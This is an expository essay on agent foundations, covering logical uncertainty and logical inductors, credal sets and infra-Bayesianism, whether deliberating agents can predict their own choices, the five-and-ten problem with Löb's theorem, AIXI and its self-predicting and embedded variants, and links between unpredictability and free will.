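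The agent's uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, which concerns something that already follows from what the agent knows. Agents often have both kinds at once. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program the agent knows. The agent may be unsure of the output because it hasn't seen the input, or because it hasn't worked out what the program will do.

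### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory allows a credence of one half about the coin but not about the digit. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is even, that fact follows from arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The agent must therefore be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is odd, the agent must give "even" a probability of 0. The requirement to be certain of every consequence of what one knows is called logical omniscience.

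The same problem arises in formal theories of knowledge, where an agent knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives the example of someone who multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells the agent the product. The product has the same prime factors in every possible world, so by this definition the agent knows them, even if it has no computer. Wolpert calls this absurd and proposes a definition of knowledge based on the ability to answer questions correctly.

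The Dutch book argument is the usual support for treating omniscience as an ideal that real agents only approximate, but it seems to show that an agent calculates more slowly than the bookmaker betting against it, not that the agent reasons badly. According to the argument, an agent whose credences break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that the bookmaker only has to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't. If the bookmaker has calculated that the digit is odd, it can sell the agent a bet on "even" for 50 cents.

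The ideal is also out of reach for any program, however long it runs before answering. Suppose a program gave every sentence of arithmetic a probability, obeyed all the laws of probability and gave every theorem a probability of 1. We could go through the sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, whichever was more probable given those already accepted. The accepted sentences would form a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic that a program could list, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by Barkley Rosser, rules out.

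A simple repair is to require B to be at least as probable as A only after the agent has proved that A implies B. But this barely constrains what the agent believes before it finds the proof. The agent could still be 99 percent sure, for no reason, that some distant digit is a 9.

### Credences as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker version of the Dutch book test. Each day, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true, and its price is the agent's credence in the sentence. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences.

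The bookmakers are programs called traders, which buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. Each trader must run in polynomial time, meaning that it computes its strategy for day n in at most some fixed power of n steps. An assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences is plausible on a given day if it is consistent, by propositional logic alone, with what the theorem prover has proved so far. A trader exploits the agent if the value of the trader's holdings, over all days and all plausible assignments, is bounded below but not above. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

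For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the theorem prover proves it on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never risks more than $5, and after the proof it gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If the theorem prover proves that at least one of two sentences is true, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents, then buying one share of each costs 50 cents, and the two shares together are worth at least $1.

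An agent must learn from patterns to pass this test. If a fast program can find a mathematical pattern that a logical inductor's prices don't reflect, some trader can make money from it, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard. On day n, their algorithm takes the first n traders from a list that includes every polynomial-time trader. It copies each trader once for every whole-dollar budget and scales down each copy's trades so that the copy can't lose more than its budget. It then combines the copies into one trading firm, giving the kth trader's copy with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2^(k+b).

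The algorithm next searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. It uses a rule that raises the price of every sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged, just as it guaranteed the traffic office a correct forecast. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The theorem requires the rule to be continuous, so a trader can't switch suddenly from buying to selling as a price crosses 50 cents.

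On day n, the algorithm tries fractions as prices until it finds a set at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true. The firm's gains therefore never total more than $1. If a trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited money, and the firm would receive a fixed share of it. The other copies could cost the firm at most $2, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

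### What the prices learn

The price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and that of every theorem is $1, but the agent only approaches these limits.

An agent that has to act cares more about what happens before then. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run, and no general proof of this pattern exists. A logical inductor will still learn it, and by day n will be nearly certain that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program that far would take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the others.

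The price of a sentence about a digit of π depends on how hard the digit is to calculate. A polynomial-time trader can calculate the nth digit on day n, so as n grows, the price of "the nth digit is even" on day n approaches $1 if the sentence is true and $0 if it is false. But if the nth sentence is about a digit so far along that no trader can calculate it in time, and no trader can pick out a subset of these digits in which the share of even digits isn't half, the price on day n approaches 50 cents. If it kept falling below 40 cents, a trader could buy on those days, win half its bets and gain at least 10 cents per bet on average. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are this unpredictable. The price of each sentence will still move to $0 or $1 once the agent has had time to calculate the digit.

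Logical inductors are well calibrated in a limited sense. If the agent keeps pricing sentences near 80 cents, and the share of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80 percent. But the share may never converge. For example, the first sentence might depend on whether one distant digit is even, the next ten on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. An agent that can't calculate the digits should give every sentence a credence of one half. Yet the latest group always contains about 90 percent of the sentences so far, so the share that are true keeps swinging between above 90 percent and below 10 percent. The theorem guarantees only that the average price and the share of true sentences come close to each other again and again.

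A logical inductor also always assigns a credence to whether a machine will halt. The agent in the world with a universal machine beside a coin needed such a credence, and the transition probabilities didn't supply one. If the machine never halts but the agent's axioms can't prove it, the agent's credence that it halts stays above zero forever. The agent still learns not to wait, because for any computable function f, its credence that the machine halts within f(n) steps approaches zero as n grows. Other algorithms leave doubts like this too. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computable method whose credences become consistent in the limit can approach certainty in every true claim of the form "this holds for all numbers".

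### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A sentence can also be about the market's own prices. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents. Like Holton's box, it makes any confident forecast wrong, because it is false at a price of 99 cents and true at 1 cent. Each such sentence is definitely true or false on its day, so it has no correct forecast, just as a device without a coin had none. But over a series of these sentences, the prices approach 80 cents and end up so close to it that no trader can tell whether a price is above or below.

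This also shows that a logical inductor can't run in polynomial time. If it did, a trader could calculate the day's price before trading, find out whether the sentence was true, and gain about 20 cents or more every time. So the agent has to calculate more than the traders it guards against.

Logical inductors also learn to trust their later beliefs. Write Pₙ for the price on day n, Eₙ for the agent's expectation on that day, and f(n) for some later day. For any series of sentences φₙ that a fast program can write down,

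$$P_n(\varphi_n) \approx E_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big]$$

and the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. If the agent expects to find a conjecture 90 percent likely next month, it should already find it 90 percent likely. Roughly speaking, it will also give a sentence a credence of at least 95 percent on the assumption that its later credence will be above 95 percent. It makes an exception for sentences that its later belief would make false.

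### No guarantee on any particular day

All these results are about the long run, so the agent can't conclude from them that one half is the right credence for the 87,653rd digit today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it still counts as a logical inductor.

No program can calculate how long the agent must wait for good prices either. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, and compute a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. We could then test whether a sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence had no proof, its price would settle below $1, so it would eventually be below one of these levels after the day computed for it. This test would decide which sentences of arithmetic are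 provable, which no program can do.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. It tests each possible set of prices against every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades, and 300 sentences have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. It doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about, either. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is mainly valuable as evidence that useful credences about unfinished calculations don't require logical omniscience.

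### When one number is too many

An agent may have no good reason to choose any single credence. In an example from *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026), a robot's attempt to move forward succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Uncertainty about the probability itself is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. The agent can represent it with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that includes its boundary and every mixture of its members.

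If the robot needs two successful moves to reach a goal, its chance of success is between 0.36 and 0.81. A common rule is to choose the action a with the best worst-case expected payoff:

$$\max_a \; \min_{P \in C} \; E_P[u(a)]$$

where C is the credal set and u(a) is the payoff. If reaching the goal is worth $1, an agent that follows this rule prefers a certain 40 cents to making the attempt. An agent that uses the midpoint of 0.75 for each move would value the attempt at about 56 cents and make it.

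*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) discusses the objection that using sets of distributions can prevent an agent from learning. If an agent starts with every possible distribution over coin tosses, then even after a thousand heads, its set still includes distributions that make tails certain on the next toss. The agent can avoid this by starting with a somewhat smaller set. Laplace's rule in effect adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record. If the agent instead allows the two imaginary tosses to be divided in any proportion, then after h heads in n tosses its probabilities for heads range from h/(n + 2) to (h + 2)/(n + 2). The range is 0 to 1 before any tosses, but only about 0.701 to 0.703 after 702 heads in a thousand tosses.

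Credal sets are especially useful to an agent that is too small to model its whole world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, and the true hypothesis may be too large for the agent to represent. A credal set can describe just part of the world. If every second digit from a device is 0 and the agent can find no rule for the others, it can use the set of all distributions in which every second digit is 0, and rely on the zeros without modelling the rest. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies agents that choose repeatedly between options and have to learn which credal set applies.

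Infra-Bayesianism, a theory founded by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, develops this approach. It also judges actions by their worst-case expectation, but each member of the set has an offset as well as a probabilistic part, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains. An example shows why an offset can help. A hidden switch is in position 1 or 2, and the agent has no probability for either. Someone then tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the agent gets $1 if the switch is in position 1. If it lands heads, the agent can either take 40 cents or make a bet that pays $1 if the switch is in position 2.

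Before the toss, the agent should plan to bet, because its expected payoff is then 50 cents whichever position the switch is in. Planning to take the 40 cents would give an expected payoff of only 20 cents with the switch in position 2. But if the coin lands heads and the agent only updates each distribution, the bet might now pay nothing, so under the worst-case rule the agent takes the 40 cents and abandons its plan. It can avoid this by keeping a record of what it expected to receive after tails. It still halves each payoff after heads, then adds an offset of 50 cents for position 1 and nothing for position 2. The worst cases are again 50 cents for betting and 20 cents for taking the money.

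### Where the difference affects a decision

An agent should treat the coin and the digit alike when it has to bet once, has no time to calculate, and faces nobody who knows more. If it can win $10 by guessing heads or tails, or even or odd, any guess has an expected value of $5. But if it has to guess the position of the hidden switch, it can improve its worst case by tossing a coin to choose. A random guess has an expected value of $5 whichever position is correct, while naming position 1 has an expected value of zero if the switch is in the other position.

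If it has more time, the agent should treat the coin and the digit differently. Paying $1 to calculate the digit raises its expected winnings from $5 to $10, but no calculation will help it predict a future toss. To learn about the switch, the agent needs to look at it or ask someone who has.

The agent should also consider who is offering the bet. If a stranger sells a $1 ticket on heads for 45 cents, and the agent knows the coin is fair, it should buy. If the stranger offers a ticket on "even" at the same price, the agent should first consider whether the stranger has a faster computer and already knows the answer. Caution about the worst case makes most sense when an opponent may have set the switch. Without an opponent, the same caution can cost the agent money, as when a robot takes 40 cents although its real chance of success is 0.81.

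The agent can usually ignore the fact that one answer about the digit is logically impossible. It doesn't know which one, so it can prepare for both, as it would for heads and tails. The impossibility is harder to ignore when the unfinished calculation is the agent's own decision. If the agent is a deterministic program with fixed inputs, every option except the one it will choose is impossible in the same way, yet it has to compare them all.

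## How can an agent predict its own actions while choosing them?

Suppose an agent has stayed home on nine of its last ten free evenings and is now deciding whether to stay home again or go to the theatre. An onlooker who knows this record might have a credence of 0.9 that it will stay home. It is less clear whether the agent can hold the same credence while it is still deciding. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought it could not, and his slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

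In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) separates two versions of this claim. On the weak thesis, a deliberating agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of exactly 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, which Levi shared with Wolfgang Spohn, it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi applied this only to the choice the agent is making now, so the agent could still predict what it will choose next week.

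### Betting on oneself

Spohn's argument assumes that an agent reveals its credences through the bets it accepts. Someone with a credence of 2/3 in rain should pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $15 if it rains, and up to $4 for one that pays $6. Suppose an evening at home is worth $10 to the agent and an evening at the theatre is worth $7. Someone offers the agent a $10 ticket that pays $15 if the agent goes to the theatre. The agent should buy the ticket and go, which is worth $7 + $5 = $12. A $4 ticket that pays $6 has the same odds, but buying it and going is worth only $7 + $2 = $9, so the agent should refuse it and stay at home. Because the agent's choice depends on how much it can gain, the odds it accepts don't reveal a credence that it will go to the theatre.

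Levi restated his argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Suppose an agent prefers to stay at home and can make sure that it does. It should then pay anything up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays at home. If its credence equals this betting rate, it is certain that it will stay. But Levi also held that an option isn't available to an agent that is certain not to take it. Only the best options would then be available, and the rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He concluded that a deliberating agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its options.

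Rabinowicz accepts that bets can't measure these credences, because the offer of a bet gives the agent a new reason to act and so changes what it expects to do. But the credences may still exist, just as a drop of water has a temperature even if a hot thermometer can't measure it. Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would avoid the problem, in which the agent agrees to trade a ticket on its own action without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell. The agent then has no extra reason to act either way, though he admits that it would rarely have no idea which side of the trade it will be on.

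Spohn also argued that these probabilities would be useless, since the agent chooses what it likes best. Rabinowicz suggests that they can save an agent time, by letting it barely consider options it is unlikely to choose, and that self-prediction can explain why some decisions are unstable. Suppose a man can flee to Damascus or Aleppo, and believes that Death has correctly predicted his choice and will be waiting there. As he becomes more likely to choose Aleppo, he has more reason to expect Death in Aleppo, so Damascus looks better. As he then becomes more likely to choose Damascus, Aleppo looks better for the same reason.

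The philosopher James Joyce thinks that deliberation requires self-prediction. In his model, as described in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019), the agent becomes more confident that it will decide to stay at home as staying comes to look better. This confidence helps cause the decision, so the belief supplies its own evidence and isn't wishful thinking. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I will probably do this, so I should" is a bad argument, and says that a deliberating agent may ignore its record of nine evenings out of ten.

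Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words, because Joyce counts a forming intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't. They imagine a phone assistant that calculates probabilities for its owner's choices while the owner deliberates. The agent has credences about its options if we count the phone as part of the agent, and otherwise it may not. I think they're right. A program can store the number 0.9, and what its decision rule does with that number matters more than whether we call it a belief.

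### Five dollars or ten

Many decision rules compare options by the payoff the agent expects *given* each action. If A is the agent's action and U is its payoff, the usual formula is

$$P(U = u \mid A = a) = \frac{P(U = u \text{ and } A = a)}{P(A = a)}$$

If the agent is certain that it won't do a, the denominator is 0 and the formula gives no answer. An agent that uses this formula therefore has to obey the weak thesis. An agent could instead treat conditional probabilities as basic, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did, but it would still need some way to find the right ones for actions it knows it won't take.

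An agent that predicts its own actions while choosing them can choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show this in *Embedded Agency* with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but if it reasons about its own program, it can take the $5 because of Löb's theorem (1955).

Write □P for the statement that a certain theory T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, proves P. Löb's theorem is:

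$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

where ⊢ means "proves". The statement □P → P only expresses that if T proves P, then P is true, so we might expect T to prove it for every P. By Löb's theorem, T can do this only when it also proves P itself. For example, let P be "0 = 1". If T could prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

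The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as Kleene's programs use their own text. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and from these two results it can derive P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P. We assumed that T proves □P → P, so T also proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore □L, and therefore P. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists the three properties of provability that such arguments need. First, if T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Second, T proves that it has this first property. Third, T proves that if "A" and "if A, then B" are both provable, then B is provable.

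### How the agent talks itself out of ten dollars

In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the universe is a very simple program in which the payoff U equals the value of the bill the agent takes. The agent has the text of both programs, the universe's and its own. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 gives some payoff x, that taking the $10 gives some payoff y, and that x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence

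$$(A = 5 \to U = 5) \;\text{ and }\; (A = 10 \to U = 0)$$

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of this kind and takes the $5.
2. The payoff equals the value of the bill, so U = 5, and the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if A = 10, then U = 0" is true whenever A = 10 is false, so the second half of P is also true.
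4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's theory can carry out these steps because it has both programs, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

None of these steps contains a mistake. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't fix the problem, because the argument applies to any search that is long enough. A real search must stop at some point, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

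A self-fulfilling proof can also help an agent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. The program cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise it defects. Suppose it plays against a copy of itself. If such a proof exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion will be true. By the limited-length version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists whenever k is large enough, so the copies cooperate without simulating each other.

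### Repairs and what they cost

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problem often remains even though no real agent is completely certain what it will do. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95 percent. An agent may also have strange expectations about actions it is unlikely to take. For example, an agent that always turns left may think it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect turning right to end badly.

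The agent could instead occasionally pick an action at random, which is called epsilon-exploration. If it faces the same choice often enough, it will learn that the $10 bill is worth $10. An agent that picks a bill at random one time in a hundred loses only 2.5 cents per choice on average, compared with always taking the $10. But exploring doesn't help an agent that chooses only once, and it is dangerous if one of the actions is fatal.

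A different repair is to have the agent search for proofs about the payoffs of both actions, shortest first, and take the bill favoured by the first proof it finds. In the simple universe, the agent quickly proves that the $5 bill gives 5 and the $10 bill gives 10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this can fail if we replace the universe's program with a more complicated one that does the same thing. The proof of the true payoffs becomes longer, while the spurious proof hardly changes in length and may now come first.

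A comment in the online discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* describes the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take the $5 takes the $10. If the agent can search every possible proof and applies this rule before doing anything else, Step 1 of the argument fails, because a proof of P no longer guarantees that the agent takes the $5. For the step to work, the theory would also have to prove that it has no proof of "the agent takes the $5". That would amount to proving its own consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. The rule in effect builds the weak thesis into the agent, because a sound theory can't prove which bill the agent will take. But the rule could be dangerous if the theory is unsound, since a mistaken proof that the agent will stay on the pavement would send it into the traffic.

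One commenter in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* prefers a rule based on guarantees. For each action, the agent finds the highest minimum payoff it can prove, and it takes the action with the highest guarantee. Taking the $10 bill guarantees at least $10, because the payoff equals the bill's value. A sound theory can't prove that taking the $5 bill brings at least $1,000. If that were the highest guarantee, the agent would take the $5 bill and receive only $5, so the guarantee would be false. If the $10 bill had an equal or higher guarantee and the agent took it instead, that guarantee would be false for the same reason.

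However, the agent can be sure it has found the highest guarantee only if it knows what its theory does *not* prove, which in general requires a halting oracle. According to *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, researchers later restated such problems in provability logic, which is decidable, so an ordinary computer can run the agent. Their method, modal UDT (after updateless decision theory), doesn't need the chicken rule, but it can only handle problems that provability logic can express.

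We could also block step 1 by leaving the agent's program out of the theory, but this restores a barrier between the agent and the world. The agent then needs a separate way to recognise its copies. If the theory includes the program, searching for proofs can do this, because some proof will identify every copy of the agent in the world and show what follows from their shared choice, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains.

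The agent and the universe in the five-and-ten problem are deterministic, so any uncertainty the agent has about its action comes from computation, not chance.

### Agents outside the world

Keeping some uncertainty about one's own choice creates another problem. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) gives an example in which an agent must choose one of n closed boxes, and a predictor knows the agent's credences about which one it will choose. The predictor puts a dollar in the first box to which the agent assigns a credence of at most 1/n. There is always such a box, because the credences add up to 1. The agent can work out which box holds the dollar, but its credence that it will choose that box is at most 1/n. With ten boxes, it must be at least 90 percent confident that it will choose an empty one.

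The agent could still choose the right box if the part that makes decisions isn't bound by the part that forms credences. But if the agent had predicted this choice, the dollar would have been in another box. The predictor is a counterpredictive device that responds to the agent's credences about its own choice.

Hoang points out that this can't happen to AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI sends actions to its environment and receives observations and rewards, and nothing in the environment can respond to its beliefs about its own choice. It has a prior ξ, a weighted mixture of all computable environments in which simpler ones get more weight. After a history h of actions, observations and rewards, it chooses

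$$a = \arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h, a)$$

where Q* is the total future reward it expects, according to ξ, if it does a now and then acts in the best possible way. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the computable environments it considers can contain an exact copy of it. It may be uncertain about its environment, either because it doesn't know which environment it is in or because that environment involves chance. But the theory gives it no uncertainty about itself.

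Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who can hold the whole game in his mind and affects it only through the controller. An agent inside the world differs from this player in four ways:

- It has no well-defined input and output channels. For example, a copy of it elsewhere may make the same choice.
- It is smaller than the world, so it can't store an exact model of it. The true world may not be among its hypotheses at all.
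- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- It consists of the same kind of parts as everything else, so its parts can change, or even work against each other.

Demski and Garrabrant present these as open problems, and they don't offer a complete theory of such agents.

### Replacing planning with self-prediction

Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues changed one part of AIXI in 2023. Their agent, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions from its past behaviour, using a weighted mixture ζ of possible policies. A policy is a rule that gives probabilities for the next action after any history. Self-AIXI chooses

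$$a = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_\xi(h, a)$$

which is the action with the highest expected reward if the agent afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI has to plan its later actions, and with five possible actions at each step there are nearly ten million sequences of ten actions. Self-AIXI compares only the five actions it could take now and predicts the rest.

Suppose an agent can either take $5 or open a door. Behind the door are two labelled boxes, one with $10 and the other empty. AIXI opens the door because it plans to take the $10. If Self-AIXI assigns a 0.6 probability that it would pick the full box, it expects $6 from opening the door, so it opens the door too. Inside, it compares the boxes directly and takes the $10. This gives it evidence about how it behaves in such rooms, so it will value the door more highly next time.

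Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that the expected reward of Self-AIXI approaches that of AIXI as the history grows longer. The theorem assumes that the policies in the mixture include Self-AIXI's own policy, and that the self-model makes sensible predictions about what the agent would do after actions it doesn't take. The second assumption has to exclude cases in which a false belief about itself leads an agent to choose a smaller reward. For example, if Self-AIXI started with a probability of 0.4 that it would pick the full box, opening the door would seem to be worth only $4. It would take the $5 every time and never get the evidence to correct its prediction.

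Satisfying the first assumption is another grain-of-truth problem, because Self-AIXI's policy depends on a mixture that must already include that policy. Wyeth and colleagues solve it with a reflective oracle.

Self-AIXI's rule and history determine its action, except when actions tie. Its uncertainty about itself is computational, because it predicts its later actions instead of working them out. With a reflective oracle, the uncertainty can also come from real chance, because the oracle sometimes answers at random.

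### Predicting actions and observations together

Self-AIXI still has one model for itself and another for its environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine them. Their "embedded Bayesian agent" has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent. Each hypothesis λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its percepts, meaning its observations and rewards. If w(λ) is the initial weight of a universe, and λ(h) is the probability that this universe gives to the whole history h, the agent's prediction is

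$$\rho(h) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h)$$

The agent uses these predictions to plan its actions. Because one hypothesis covers both the agent and its surroundings, the agent's actions can be evidence about other things, such as what a similar agent will do.

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. The first agent is 80 percent sure that the second runs the same program and will make the same choice. Otherwise, it thinks the second will cooperate with probability 0.5, whatever the first does. If the first agent stays 80 percent sure whichever choice it makes, it expects the second to cooperate with probability 0.9 if the first cooperates and 0.1 if the first defects. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 and defecting is worth 0.1 × $5 + 0.9 × $1 = $1.40, so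 the first agent cooperates.

This is evidential decision theory, which favours the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. If the second agent will cooperate with fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 4p + 1, so a causal agent always defects.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives the opposite advice, that an agent should learn only from the effects of its actions and not from the actions themselves. Suppose a model has learned from an expert who always opens whichever of two boxes contains a prize. The model doesn't know where the prize is and picks box 1 at random. If it then treats its choice as though the expert had made it, it will become certain that the prize is in box 1. If it instead treats the choice as an intervention from outside, it will still assign box 1 a probability of one half.

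I think the two cases are compatible. The model has the wrong hypothesis about itself, since its choice carries no information about the prize. An embedded Bayesian agent would also keep its credence at one half if it knew it was choosing at random. But it could make the same mistake if it gave too much weight to universes in which it was the expert.

Meulemans and colleagues' central theorem assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, which contains the agent itself. Under this assumption, called a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. They prove that when several such agents interact, their behaviour approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how similar the other agents are to it.

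These beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes, as they were for the two Matching Pennies players who never departed from their routines. Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, which depends on the agents' true similarities, but the theorem guarantees only the subjective kind.

Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the grain-of-truth assumption by using reflective oracles and a prior that covers every computable universe and gives more weight to simple ones. Such a prior also gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents. If two agents run the same million-bit program, a description of the universe has to include that program only once, while two unrelated programs of that length would take about two million bits. The researchers prove that, with this kind of prior, the agent's own policy is always informative about its environment. But the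 agent may learn little from its policy, and further evidence may show that the other agents are quite different.

An embedded Bayesian agent can be uncertain about itself because the laws of its universe may be stochastic. Even if they aren't, it doesn't know which universe it is in or which program it is running.

### An agent made of the environment's own parts

An agent inside a computable world could not contain a reflective oracle. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study a more limited agent, which the environment itself simulates. The environment is a Markov process, so its next state depends only on its present one. It can carry out any computation, and every part of it follows the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. An agent is a finite group of cells that receives inputs, updates its internal state and produces outputs.

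If the cells that influence the agent over a given number of ticks are exactly its input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary policy acting in an environment it can only partly observe. This gives us back the usual division between agent and environment, although both are made of the same cells.

The agent's capacity can't exceed the size of its internal state, so it can't produce some patterns of behaviour. It may also be unable to store the information it needs to predict itself. In the Game of Life, a cell's state after t ticks can depend on any cell up to t squares away. If an agent is a square of 20 by 20 cells, its state 100 ticks from now can depend on 48,000 cells around it, but it has only 400 bits to record them. Lewandowski and colleagues consider only deterministic environments, so the agent's uncertainty about itself comes from its limited memory, computing power and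 view of the cells around it rather than from chance.

They also propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity. It is the difference between the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's future behaviour on its own and its complexity given the past:

$$I = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

An agent that always does the same thing has near-zero interactivity, and so does one that acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on an agent's maximum interactivity that depend on its capacity. But the measure doesn't distinguish adaptation from repetition. A machine that endlessly replays one random thousand-bit recording would score about 1,000 bits without adapting to anything.

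An agent can't work out its own interactivity exactly, because searching through all the relevant programs takes more resources than it has. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore approximate it by comparing the prediction errors of an agent that keeps learning with those it would make if it stopped. They prove that an agent trying to maximise this quantity does worse if it stops learning. This is almost true by definition, since the two sets of errors are then the same, so their difference is zero.

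In the experiment, each agent observed only its own actions, so it had full control over what it had to predict. A multi-layer network with only linear operations sustained its interactivity by producing slowly changing waves. A network with nonlinear operations, which can represent more complicated behaviour, failed to keep producing actions it could learn to predict.

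## Do limits on prediction give an agent free will or autonomy?

An agent choosing between the theatre and an evening at home may be unable to foresee its choice, and so may everyone else. This doesn't by itself show that the agent has free will, which is roughly the control over one's actions that responsibility requires. Compatibilists think an agent can have free will in a deterministic world, and incompatibilists deny it. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will, so their view requires that the complete state of the world and the laws leave more than one future open. Unpredictability doesn't guarantee this, because a determined future can be unpredictable too.

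### Unpredictable machines and predictable people

Rummens and Cuypers say that MacKay and most others in the debate of the 1960s and 1970s assumed a direct link between freedom and unpredictability. Rummens and Cuypers reject that link in both directions. A machine that does the opposite of every forecast it receives is unpredictable to anyone who has to tell it the forecast, but it isn't free. And if someone predicts that you will help your neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, and you see no good reason not to help, the prediction doesn't make your choice any less free.

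Incompatibilists can accept both examples. They worry that the past and the laws of nature leave you no alternative, and a neighbour's correct guess is hardly evidence of that.

Rummens and Cuypers think the paradox of predictability may matter to free will in a different way. Some mechanisms defy a forecast only under certain conditions. For example, you might defy a forecast of your behaviour if you learn that the forecaster wants to manipulate you, or that the forecast rests on a biological urge you would rather not act on. Whether you could overcome the urge depends on how your brain works. They call this selective ability to defy forecasts "take-it-or-leave-it control" and point out that an agent can have it in a deterministic world.

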